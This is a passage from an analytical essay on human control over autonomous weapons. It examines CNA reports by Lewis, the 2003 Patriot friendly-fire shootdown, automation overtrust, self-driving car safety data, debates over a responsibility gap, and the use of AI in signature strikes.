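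Lewis prefers the broader accounts, which do give a more realistic picture of how a modern air force works. But they describe what Western staffs do, whereas the Red Cross is trying to work out what the law requires. A description of practice can show where people exercise control, but not how much control is enough. Under the broader accounts, a staff that went through all six phases carelessly would still have exercised control throughout.

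Ekelhof also excludes weapons used in self-defense, because there is little time to plan and nobody goes through the full targeting cycle. One of her examples is the Patriot air defense system, which is Lewis's main example of control across the whole process.

### The Patriot shootdown of April 2, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

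On April 2, 2003, Patriot units were near Karbala, in central Iraq, to protect advancing US troops from missiles that might carry chemical weapons. Two Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 radar surveillance aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. The Patriot radar also tracked them, but the system listed them as unknown and did not link them to the E-3's report. According to CNA, it then misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. An operator ordered the launchers into operation without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system automatically fired a missile that killed the pilot.

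An earlier accident helps explain the order. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with air defense systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's later efforts to keep Patriot crews vigilant, gives the background in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A Patriot unit had already shot down a British Tornado during the invasion, so commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. They kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the apparent missile showed up, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer did not know, or forgot, that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire.

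Hawley also gives a different account of the radar track. He writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track with no object behind it. The interceptor flew toward the false track, used its own seeker to search for a missile, and found the F/A-18. The difference affects which safeguards would have worked. If the system misclassified a real aircraft, an operator could have discovered the mistake by comparing the track with the E-3's report, but a false track would have had no matching aircraft to find. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot accidents and wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

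The accident could have been prevented at many points. Lewis identifies most of the points below, and the others come from Hawley, the Defense Science Board and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

1. In the years before the war, the Army could have trained crews to keep track of everything in the air. An Army briefing found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the necessary skills.
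2. The Pentagon could have repaired the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.
3. Planners could have placed the Patriot units somewhere else.
4. Planners could have set up return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft flying back to base.
5. After the Tornado accident, commanders could have taken the units out of automatic mode.
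6. The E-3's crew could have monitored the data links and worked toward a picture of the sky that everyone shared.
7. The Patriot operators could have followed the aircraft in their area and compared other units' reports with their own radar.
8. The operator could have examined the track before ordering the launchers into operation.
9. The unit could have told a higher headquarters, which might have known about the F/A-18s, that it was about to engage.

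In the Red Cross's scheme, ordering the launchers into operation counts as activation, and the automatic launch belongs to the last stage. Lewis's point is that looking only at those two moments misses most of the list. He presented the case at the UN talks in Geneva the following month, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018).

The list was made with hindsight, and some of these precautions had drawbacks. Moving the Patriots might have left troops exposed to chemical attack. Return corridors could have made aircraft easier for Iraqi gunners to find. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley believes that this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, there were no more missiles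 to intercept.

Lewis presents the shootdown as an example of fallible human judgment in decisions to fire, but nobody decided to fire. The officer wanted to get ready, and the system launched a missile. In semi-automatic mode, it would have waited for an operator's approval, so the case is partly evidence for requiring a person to approve each shot. Lewis could reply that the crews would have approved the shot anyway. Hawley's account supports that reply, since Hawley says the crews trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do.

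One of the failures was an attempt at control earlier in the targeting process. Commanders put the launchers on standby to give people time to think, but an officer under pressure misunderstood how the plan worked, and it failed. The Defense Science Board, which Lewis had briefed three times, recommended return corridors and better data sharing, but it also wanted "more operator involvement and control" in running a battery. It treated earlier control and control close to the moment of firing as complementary.

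Lewis proposes judging autonomous weapons by their outcomes, and wants states to compare their rates of inadvertent engagements with those of other weapons. Patriot's record shows that this is difficult, because states would first have to agree on how to calculate the rate. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none did any damage, which the Defense Science Board called a substantial success. But two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, which makes it look dangerous. It looks very safe when measured against the about 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, because it shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

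Identifying friendly aircraft is still a problem. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s, although nobody died. Days later, New Lines Magazine's *‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) reported that most people suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The cause was still under investigation at the time.

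### A safety net and easier missions first

Lewis calls his alternative to trigger control a "safety net". No single measure in it will catch every mistake, but each should catch some. Part of it consists of careful targeting habits. Troops should wait when they don't have to attack at once, look again for civilians they may have missed, and consider whether they have misidentified the target.

Policy is another part of human control. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Lewis wants states to add their own rules for buying and using autonomous weapons, as the United States did with Directive 3000.09, and to share guidance with each other. He also calls for new ways of testing. Traditional tests suit weapons that behave predictably, but an autonomous system may adapt over time, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

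These measures are at very different stages of development. Soldiers practiced the targeting habits in real operations, but Lewis does not explain how a weapon would reproduce a soldier's patience or suspicion of having made a mistake. A commander might set limits in advance, or software might have to take the second look. The new tests Lewis calls for are needed, but Lewis does not provide them.

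Lewis also wants states to consider where and how they would use a weapon. UN delegates often discuss the hardest case, a machine that must tell insurgents from civilians in a city. He compares this to judging a very large bomb by its effects on a crowded street, even though the US military dropped its biggest one in 2017 in a place where it expected no civilians. He suggests a "crawl-walk-run" approach. States would first use autonomous weapons under water or in air defense, where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and against targets such as missiles, military aircraft and armored vehicles. They would learn from the results before trying anything harder. He also asks whether weapons that defend people should have different rules, but doesn't answer the question.

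Lewis's main example shows that air defense is not an easy case. He concedes that the risk of friendly fire remains. Civilians can be at risk too, because airliners share the sky. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the highly automated Aegis air defense system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. A person made that decision, so the disaster also supports Lewis's claim about human error. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data and judged the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

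Lewis also does not say how well a weapon must perform before a military moves from crawling to walking, or who would decide. In a long war, commanders might not wait to learn the lessons. Ekelhof warns that states could abandon their own limits in a major conflict if their enemies accept more risk.

Some military writers now also approach autonomous weapons by mission. The US Army War College monograph examines three roles for them: attacking critical targets, protecting forces and keeping an enemy out of an area. Its foreword calls when, where and how to use the weapons one of the most important questions for the Pentagon. This is close to Lewis's view of context, though he orders missions more strictly, making harder uses depend on results from easier ones.

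### Trusting the software too much

The whole targeting process also includes software that doesn't fire weapons. In the Patriot case, a computer labeled an aircraft as a missile and marked it as eligible for attack. CNA warns that operators may trust such a recommendation without question, and that target-identifying AI such as Project Maven's could have the same effect. Lewis compares this to Tesla drivers who left all the driving to an "autopilot" that was not designed for it. He wants designers and trainers to make sure that operators trust such systems only as far as the systems' abilities justify, but he doesn't want militaries to give the systems up.

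*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* describes how software may influence targeting more subtly. An analyst cannot watch all the video that drones record, so software may choose what to show and attach labels such as "combatant" or "hostile intent". A commander could then carefully review every proposed target without seeing what the software had left out. Ekelhof thinks such programs may affect who dies at least as much as an autonomous weapon would. She also mentions the opposite danger, that people will distrust good software and ignore it.

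Hawley saw Patriot crews come to trust the system too much. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, and then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about overreliance on automation. After the 2003 accidents, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

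Hawley is less hopeful than Lewis that training can solve the problem. Operators of an automated system have little to do for long periods and must then react within seconds. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army now teaches crews to question the system's output, but as of 2017 similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley thinks that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even with a person at the controls. He still accepts high automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

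Excessive trust weakens the case for relying on a person at the trigger, because that person may accept whatever the screen shows. It also weakens Lewis's proposal, because earlier control protects civilians only if the people exercising it check the facts for themselves. Intelligence staff are among the first to receive AI tools, and if they use the same software as the crew, a mistake can pass through every stage without an independent check.

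Lewis also sees benefits in these tools. In Raqqa, Syria, the US-led coalition bombed a bridge, reportedly without killing any civilians. The bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and its destruction left an estimated 200,000 people without safe water. Lewis suggests that machine learning could help planners foresee such effects.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Lewis uses self-driving cars to argue that following rules is not enough. He cites an October 2015 University of Michigan study, which found that self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash but had never been at fault. In November 2017, a self-driving bus on its first day of service correctly stopped for a delivery truck, and the truck backed into it. Lewis concludes that autonomous weapons need an equivalent of defensive driving. He says they should obey IHL and also have safeguards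 against mistakes that the law does not forbid.

The crash figures are out of date, at least for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of fault. The 82 percent corresponds to 841 crashes avoided, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

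Waymo's safety record has improved as its mileage has grown. A peer-reviewed study of its first 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries after 170 million miles.

The 2015 study covered only a little over a million miles of driving, which is very little data on serious harm. According to a benchmark that Waymo published, human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles.

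Lewis's lesson holds up better than his evidence. Suppose ordinary drivers are at fault in half of their injury crashes. A car that never caused a crash, but could not avoid other people's mistakes, would then have 50 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's 82 percent reduction would mean that its cars also avoid many crashes that other drivers would have caused, which is the defensive driving Lewis had in mind. The comparison also measures outcomes, as he wants the UN talks to do.

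The new figures support his argument in a way the old ones did not, because they show that a car with nobody at the wheel can be safer than one driven by a person. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Other drivers make mistakes, but few try to deceive the car, whereas an enemy would study an autonomous weapon and look for ways to fool it. No military is likely to collect anything like 270 million miles of experience before it uses a weapon in war.

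### Insufficient or unnecessary

Lewis shows convincingly that a person at the trigger is not enough to protect civilians, but that person may still be necessary. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 80 of them mistakenly. Intelligence staff catch half of the mistakes, the commander catches half of the remaining 40, and the person who fires catches half of the remaining 20.

| | Mistaken attacks |
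|---|---|
| With all three checks | 10 |
| Without the person at the trigger | 20 |
| Without any checks | 80 |

The person at the trigger misses half of the 20 mistakes that reach this stage, but removing that person would still double the number of mistaken attacks, from 10 to 20. If the person saw only what the software shows and caught just one of the 20 mistakes, removing them would raise the number of mistaken attacks only from 19 to 20.

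Military records cannot show which case is closer to reality, since they mostly omit attacks that someone stopped. There is some evidence that people at the end of the process can see things that others cannot. The helicopter crew that flew around two suspected bombers found that they were children, which no planner could have told them. At Uruzgan the earlier stages had failed completely, and the attack stopped only when the pilots saw brightly colored clothes.

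It isn't entirely clear whether Lewis thinks a person must always control the final decision. He recommends that people exercise control both at that point and across the wider process. The Afghan evidence supports this, since troops there improved the earlier stages and kept human control over the final decision. In his summary he goes further, writing that human judgment remains essential but describing this as "not requiring a finger on a trigger". He has no evidence from operations in which a military removed the person at the trigger and civilian harm stayed the same or fell.

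Records of human mistakes also reveal nothing about how often machines would make them. The soldiers in Kunar were expecting an attack and took sickles for weapons. A machine would not have been afraid, but it might have failed to recognize a sickle too, or made some mistake that no soldier would. Lewis partly accepts this, which is why he asks states to measure both rates. He adds that if autonomous weapons prove safer, the law might even require their use as a feasible precaution. (CNA's next paper takes up the comparison between machines and soldiers in more detail.)

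Such measurements would take many attacks. If crewed aircraft harm civilians in 2 percent of their strikes, an autonomous weapon with the same rate would have about a 5 percent chance of carrying out 149 strikes in a row without harming civilians. So even a weapon that never harmed civilians would need about 149 strikes before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was safer. The strikes would also have to be of similar difficulty. Realistic tests could supply some of this evidence, but much of it would come only after a military had started using the weapon.

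Earlier decisions also go out of date. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command center. A week later, the insurgents may have left and local people may have moved back in. The building would still be on the target list, and attacking it could be a disaster even though everyone who approved the target had done their work properly. Ekelhof therefore describes target development as continuous, with staff updating the intelligence until the attack.

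Lewis has two good replies. A commander can limit where and how long a weapon operates, so that little has time to change. Lewis's safety net also includes a check for civilians whom nobody has noticed before. But that check has to happen shortly before the attack, and until software can do it reliably, a person is the obvious choice.

### What campaigners, the Red Cross and military writers want

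A project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, studied campaigners' statements and found three reasons they want human control, which it described in Just Security. They worry that there might be nobody accountable for what an autonomous weapon does, that people might stop feeling morally responsible for killing, and that the weapons might get out of control on the battlefield. Lewis's argument mainly addresses the third worry, because better targeting, policy and testing should all make weapons more predictable. It does little to address the other two. Spreading control over many people could even make accountability harder, since each would have made only part of the decision.

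Some military writers also want more than existing law requires. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook argues that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the laws of war, but that they differ so much from all earlier weapons that states should add a requirement of meaningful human control. Lewis could accept such a requirement if it covered the whole targeting process. He would object if it meant that a human had to approve every shot, because that could satisfy the rule without saving anyone.

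He can also argue that a standard based on outcomes will last longer. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) says that machines might someday outperform people in warfare, and treats this as a problem for any rule based on current technology. A limit on mistaken attacks would still make sense if machines improved. It would be harder to enforce, though, because inspectors can check whether a weapon needs a person's approval before it fires but cannot know in advance how many civilians it will kill.

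The Red Cross's position is closer to Lewis's than his criticism of the UN talks suggests. In November 2017 it told delegates that control should include predictable weapons, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, operating time and movement. Commanders would set most of these limits before anyone fired. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2020), from a joint project between the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, aimed to identify practical elements of human control. Lewis and the Red Cross disagree mainly about the ability to intervene, which Lewis treats as one safeguard among many and the Red Cross thinks the law probably requires. The ability to intervene matters least for a torpedo in an empty sea, and most in a town where civilians may return after the commander has approved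 the attack.

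## Ranking the risks (AI and Autonomy in War, 2018)

*AI and Autonomy in War*, which CNA (2018) released on August 28, examines which dangers of military AI deserve attention first. Lewis starts from the risk management rule that people should identify the largest risks before trying to reduce any. His example is the oil company BP, where Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007 and promised to put safety first. Hayward's new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and forbade them to text while driving. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. A US commission blamed management failures that left people unable to recognize and deal with the risks they faced.

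Lewis suspects that the debate over military AI is mostly about the smaller risks. He examines four common fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell civilians from fighters. He thinks these fears prompt useful debate about ethics, but judges the actual risk, measured in civilian and friendly casualties, to be low. He is more worried about testing, training and communication.

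Lewis doesn't estimate how likely each danger is or how many people it could kill, so the ranking rests on his judgment. The BP story also doesn't fit the ranking perfectly. BP guarded against small, frequent accidents and neglected a rare, enormous one, but Lewis himself gives the least weight to the largest harm on his list, which is reasonable only if that harm really is unlikely.

Several of the practical risks come from a report Lewis wrote a year earlier, CNA's *Insights for the Third Offset*. The "Third Offset" was a Pentagon strategy to use AI and autonomy to regain an advantage over rivals who had caught up with older US technology. Lewis recommended more training for operators and commanders, a new approach to testing, and measures against inadvertent engagements, all of which reappear in the 2018 paper. He also warned that US forces had long struggled to make their advanced systems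 work together. According to CNA, failures to work together make friendly fire and civilian casualties more likely, and autonomous systems could have even more such failures. The problem has lasted, and CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) is about how the Pentagon could get such systems to work together.

The 2017 recommendations listed "examining overall risks of lethal autonomy" under the heading of promoting the US military's freedom of action, alongside talks with Congress and civil society groups. The 2018 paper is such an examination. Its sponsor therefore had an interest in finding common fears exaggerated, which is a reason to look closely at critics' possible replies.

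### Fears about general AI

Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end humanity. Lewis answers that they meant general AI, which would solve all kinds of problems as a human brain does. Armed forces, he says, will use narrow AI, which performs a specific task. Google's Go programs, for example, beat human champions but would have had to start over if someone had changed the size of the board. He cites a 2016 Stanford study panel that found no imminent threat to humanity, and one researcher's guess that general AI might become possible in 50 to 250 years.

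This guess looks worse now, because by late 2026 some leading AI researchers expected general AI within a few years. Lewis's advice to discuss narrow and general AI separately does not depend on when general AI arrives, but his answer on accountability partly does, because he rules out a responsibility gap on the ground that general AI is far off.

### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Under it, people in situations that treaties do not cover remain protected by principles that come from custom and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Diplomats wrote it to settle a dispute about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, and later treaties repeat it. Some lawyers consider it redundant now that the law of war is more detailed, some use it to interpret other rules, and others treat it as a source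 of law in itself. The clause could make autonomous weapons illegal without a new treaty only under the last reading, which the United States, Britain and Russia do not accept.

Human Rights Watch (2016), an advocacy group, has argued for a preemptive ban. In an earlier document that Lewis quotes, the group argued that public discomfort with the weapons raises serious concerns under the clause. It cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed the weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel.

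Lewis accepts the broad reading for the sake of argument but replies that a poll is too weak a basis for law. People once feared telephones and computers, then changed their minds. Experts also change their minds, and they may favor the countries that lead in the technology. He would give more weight to an open debate where people must support their positions with reasons and evidence. He also mentions the idea that a unanimous UN General Assembly resolution could represent the public conscience.

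The best reply to Lewis is the figure for military personnel. They know weapons and war, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their objections. Familiarity also doesn't always lead to acceptance. Armies had used anti-personnel landmines for decades before many states agreed in 1997 to ban them. Lewis is right that a survey is not law, but the fear he set out to answer may have been broader than illegality. In the notes to CNA's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a podcast episode in which he discussed the paper, the second fear is that lethal autonomy is "unethical", and a lawful weapon can still be unethical.

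### The responsibility gap

A court can try a soldier who commits a war crime. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asked whom it should try when an autonomous weapon commits one. He imagines an aircraft run by AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out his reasoning. The designers are not responsible, because they built the machine to learn and act in ways they could not predict. The commander gave it orders but, as with a human subordinate, is not responsible if it disobeys. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that it is wrong to fight with weapons that will regularly kill people in this way.

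Lewis denies that narrow AI creates any such gap. Unlike a soldier, narrow AI has no will of its own and cannot choose to commit a crime, so Lewis would treat it like a cruise missile. After a tragedy, investigators would examine everyone from the operator to the top of the chain of command. If the weapon had malfunctioned, the person who decided to use it would be responsible, provided they could have anticipated the fault.

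That proviso is a problem for him because he writes elsewhere in the paper that AI systems can defy complete prediction and may change after testing. If one fails in a way that nobody could have anticipated, his rule leaves nobody responsible, and this can happen without general AI. Lewis's two categories of AI also leave out the hard cases that Sparrow (2016) describes in *Robots and respect*, which fall somewhere between a landmine and a human mind. These machines are so complex that, even when they work perfectly, some doubt remains about whom they will attack and why.

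Simpson and Müller, who would allow autonomous weapons under regulation, also reject Sparrow's responsibility gap, but for a better reason. They compare the weapons to child soldiers. A warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill because he knew what would probably happen, no matter how close the children are to being responsible adults. The same goes for officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous machine.

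They do concede a smaller "blameworthiness gap". If engineers build a bridge to withstand the conditions a sensible regulator requires, and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. Similarly, an army might build a weapon to a proper standard, test it and use it within its limits, and it could still kill a civilian. The army might owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect, without having done anything wrong.

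This is more convincing than Lewis's flat denial. It is also less alarming than it may sound, since a soldier's honest and reasonable mistake isn't a crime either. The danger is that an army could call every failure unforeseeable. To guard against this, Simpson and Müller would have public authorities set the required reliability in advance, and would blame them if they failed to. Lewis asks only that military policy be clear about who is responsible.

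### How safe an autonomous weapon must be

In Lewis's view, a machine's ability to tell civilians from fighters depends on where it operates. It may easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner by how each moves, but fail to distinguish an insurgent without a uniform from a local man holding a gun for self-defense. Militaries should therefore certify a weapon only for settings where it works.

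Sparrow largely agrees. He accepts that machines could become very reliable, perhaps more reliable than people, against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area. But he sees difficulties that better sensors would not remove. An old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, is no longer a lawful target, but it may look like any other warship on radar.

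It is harder to say how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. Lewis reports that Sparrow demands perfection because people can expect soldiers not to target civilians, and he objects that soldiers do not meet this standard. The evidence supports him on that, since CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. But Lewis's objection does not fully answer Sparrow's argument. Sparrow writes only that "it might be argued" that the standard is perfection, and he applies it to deliberate or negligent attacks. He knows that soldiers seldom meet it, but argues that other people's worse record is no excuse. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by saying that others kill three. Lewis's evidence consists mainly of inadvertent killings, and those that involved no negligence do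 not breach Sparrow's standard.

Much depends on whether it is negligent to send out a machine that will probably kill some civilians by mistake. Sparrow thinks that only someone who cares about nothing but the number of deaths could defend it. Yet commanders send soldiers into battle knowing that some will make mistakes, and few people call that negligent in itself. Even ICRAC, which campaigns for robot arms control, accepts in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that the principle of distinction "cannot demand absolute perfection of machines", because people cannot achieve it either.

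Lewis prefers Simpson and Müller's test, which requires an autonomous weapon to pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. They do not justify it simply by adding up deaths. In an example they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, and a government can choose among several policies.

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
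|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Fewer people die under Policy F than under E, but a million people become five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of the rest. Simpson and Müller consider that unfair. Policy G also treats people unequally, but everyone is safer than before. They argue that autonomous weapons resemble G as long as the risk to enemy civilians falls. The attacker's soldiers then face no danger, and the civilians face less than they would have faced from soldiers. If the risk to civilians rises, the attacker has moved its own soldiers' risk onto the civilians and must not use the weapon.

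Simpson and Müller's test also requires the risk to be as low as technology allows. If soldiers would have killed five civilians, a weapon that kills four is not good enough when the army could have built one that kills two. Simpson and Müller consider this an obligation, but Lewis weakens it, calling higher standards only "laudable and strategically wise".

Simpson and Müller also differ from Lewis in what they measure. They compare the total risk from a force with autonomous weapons to the total risk from a force without them, while Lewis wants to compare the performance of one system with another. Suppose soldiers would carry out 100 attacks, and 10 percent would harm civilians. Autonomous weapons cut that rate to 5 percent, but the commander, with no soldiers' lives at stake, orders 300 attacks. Harmful attacks rise from 10 to 15, so a weapon that looks twice as safe in Lewis's comparison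 fails Simpson and Müller's test. Simpson and Müller also take seriously the related worry that such weapons could make war itself more likely.

Sparrow also has an objection that does not depend on casualty rates. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that attackers must treat even their enemies as persons, and that when a machine selects the target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. He admits that the argument is strongest if the machine itself does the killing. If the machine is only a tool, whether using it shows disrespect is partly a matter of convention. Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change, and that hardly anyone now thinks artillery is disrespectful. Lewis does not address this objection.

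### A possible duty to use them

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Lewis writes that if states can show that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to civilians in certain settings, one could argue that this duty requires them to use those weapons there instead of soldiers.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, makes a moral argument with a lower threshold than Lewis's. It holds that states must deploy an autonomous weapon once it follows the laws of war as well as the average human-run system, such as a drone, because this would spare soldiers psychological harm and moral guilt. Those benefits go to the attacker, whereas Lewis's argument rests on protecting civilians, so under his argument a weapon that was only as good as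 a soldier would not create a duty.

A modest form of the legal claim is plausible. A commander who has two equally effective weapons ready, and knows that one harms fewer civilians, should use that one. It is less clear that the law obliges a state to buy a weapon it doesn't have, since "feasible" depends on what a force can do. A weapon's good record at sea also would not create a duty to use it in a town.

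Lewis says that analysts can make the necessary comparison from operational data, as they sometimes did for particular weapon platforms in Afghanistan. His own study of drones and crewed aircraft shows how much data this takes. Analysts would need to know how many attacks of each kind took place and how many harmed civilians, sorted by mission type and by how many civilians were nearby. Investigators would have to look equally hard for victims of both kinds. The records should include attacks that a soldier or a machine broke off, and identify the software version, because results from an older version might not apply to the current one. A comparison without harm rates by mission type, such as the one in the drone study's public summary, should not be the basis for a legal duty.

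Much of this data would come only from using the weapon in war. Simpson and Müller's rule is that states should license the weapons only after thorough testing and inspection. This would at least limit the number of people exposed to that first use.

### Risks in operations, institutions and policy

Lewis counts the inability to distinguish civilians among the feared problems that pose little real risk. Yet he lists attacks on civilians and friendly forces among the "serious and immediate" risks of military AI, and a weapon that attacks civilians by mistake has failed to distinguish them. He disagrees with the critics mostly about causes, looking at how a military prepares and uses the machine where they blame its limits.

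He divides human control over force into three parts. The first, operations, runs from the commander's intent to the engagement decision. The second, institutional development, covers building and testing equipment, writing doctrine and training people. The third, law and policy, governs the other two. He puts assessments, studies of real operations like those in Afghanistan, at the center because they can reveal risks nobody anticipated.

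| Part of the framework | Risks | Lewis's remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | A weakness in the system leads to a mistaken attack | Change plans, orders and targeting to compensate |
| Institutions: equipment | Lost communication, no operator to override, biased training data, changes after testing | Built-in protections, checks across several systems, better data, new kinds of tests |
| Institutions: people | Too little trust, too much trust, use for the wrong purpose | Training with the system before deployment |
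| Law and policy | Little policy on AI that supports the use of force | Legal reviews, and policies on the role of AI as well as on autonomous weapons |

Lost communication is dangerous because it removes a chance to correct mistakes. Lewis observes that units often have conflicting information and usually sort it out by talking before any harm results. An autonomous weapon that operates in secret, or where the enemy is jamming radio signals, may have only brief moments of contact. He adds that a breakdown in command could lead to unintended escalation between states. He proposes to "build in protections" but doesn't specify them. The obvious protection is more contact, but that would remove much of the reason for using autonomous weapons. Sparrow explains that militaries want autonomy partly because submarines must stay silent and because an enemy would attack communication satellites early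 in a major war.

Without an operator, nobody may notice that the data is wrong. Lewis says a system can alert a person when it receives conflicting information, but nothing would prompt an alert if all its information agreed and was misleading. For that case, he suggests comparing data from several systems. This could have helped the Patriot crew in 2003, since a surveillance aircraft had correctly reported the F/A-18s as friendly. It would help less if all the systems missed the same thing. Sparrow doubts that the alerts would work for ethical questions, because a machine that cannot judge whether an attack is justified cannot be relied on to detect when its judgment is doubtful.

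Systems that change after testing are hard to certify. Simpson and Müller want regulators to license weapons by type, as they do drugs, but this works only if all weapons of a type are the same. A military could forbid systems to learn after approval or retest them after every change, though retesting would be slow. Lewis does not choose between these options.

Lewis has more experience to draw on when he discusses trust. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some troops kept using familiar but less capable equipment, or went without, because they didn't know what the new equipment could do. Others misused it. The Army reduced these problems by letting units train with new systems before they deployed. Lewis again uses the Patriot shootdown as his example of too much trust. In this version the operator approves a target that the system recommends, whereas in his March paper the system fired automatically.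 The new version illustrates overconfidence more clearly, but it leaves out the confusion over automatic mode, which was a large part of what went wrong.

Lewis's view of military procurement also shifted. In 2017 he treated the Pentagon's slow purchasing as an obstacle and urged it to become a "fast follower" of commercial AI. A year later he wrote that the delay, an average of 91 months from the first analysis of requirements to a usable system, is often intentional because it leaves time to find problems. The two views are compatible, but a military that buys AI faster loses some of that time, and Lewis does not say how it should compensate.

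Lewis's comments on policy have held up best. He pointed out that diplomats were focused on autonomous weapons, while Project Maven was already using AI in operations and getting much less attention from policymakers. The Pentagon's main rule, Directive 3000.09, dealt with weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of steps leading to an attack, which is close to what Lewis asked for.

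*AI and Autonomy in War* lists risks for engineers to consider but seldom specifies what they should build to address them. CNA tried to fill this gap in its later studies for the Navy.

### Signature strikes and opaque targeting

Lewis's most specific proposal starts from the film *Slaughterbots*, in which small armed drones hunt people for a repressive government. He argues that the film makes no case for a new treaty on the law of war, because that law does not apply when a government kills its own citizens outside an armed conflict and already prohibits attacks on civilians in a war. But the same argument would count against the ban on landmines. Aiming landmines at civilians was already illegal, and many states still found a ban worthwhile because it also stops people from making and selling the mines.

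But the film reminds Lewis of real "signature strikes" in Pakistan, in which the United States attacked unidentified people because the available information suggested that they belonged to a militant group. Some of the dead were not militants, and several were hostages. Lewis fears that AI could make such decisions more opaque. A program might label someone a militant based on a pattern in a large data set, without anyone being able to explain why. He writes that acting on that label without independent verification seems ethically problematic and may violate the legal requirement to distinguish civilians from fighters. He wants national policies to exclude AI from signature strikes.

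Such a search could flag mostly civilians even with a low error rate. Suppose a program examines the phone and travel records of 100,000 men, 100 of whom are fighters. It correctly marks 90 of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other men, or 999 civilians. The list then contains 1,089 names, about 92 percent of them civilians. An analyst who checked the list against the same records would probably find the same suspicious patterns, so verification has to use other evidence, such as someone watching a suspect's house.

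The proposal is hard to apply as a rule. The problem with a signature strike is that the attacker infers from behavior that someone is a fighter, not that the target's identity is unknown, since soldiers in ordinary combat rarely know the names of the people they shoot at. Troops at Kunar and Uruzgan made the same kind of inference without AI. A ban on all such inferences would also cover much of the work that militaries want AI to do with drone video. A narrower ban would have to specify how much evidence from other sources is enough, and whether a program may point out a suspect if people then build the case.

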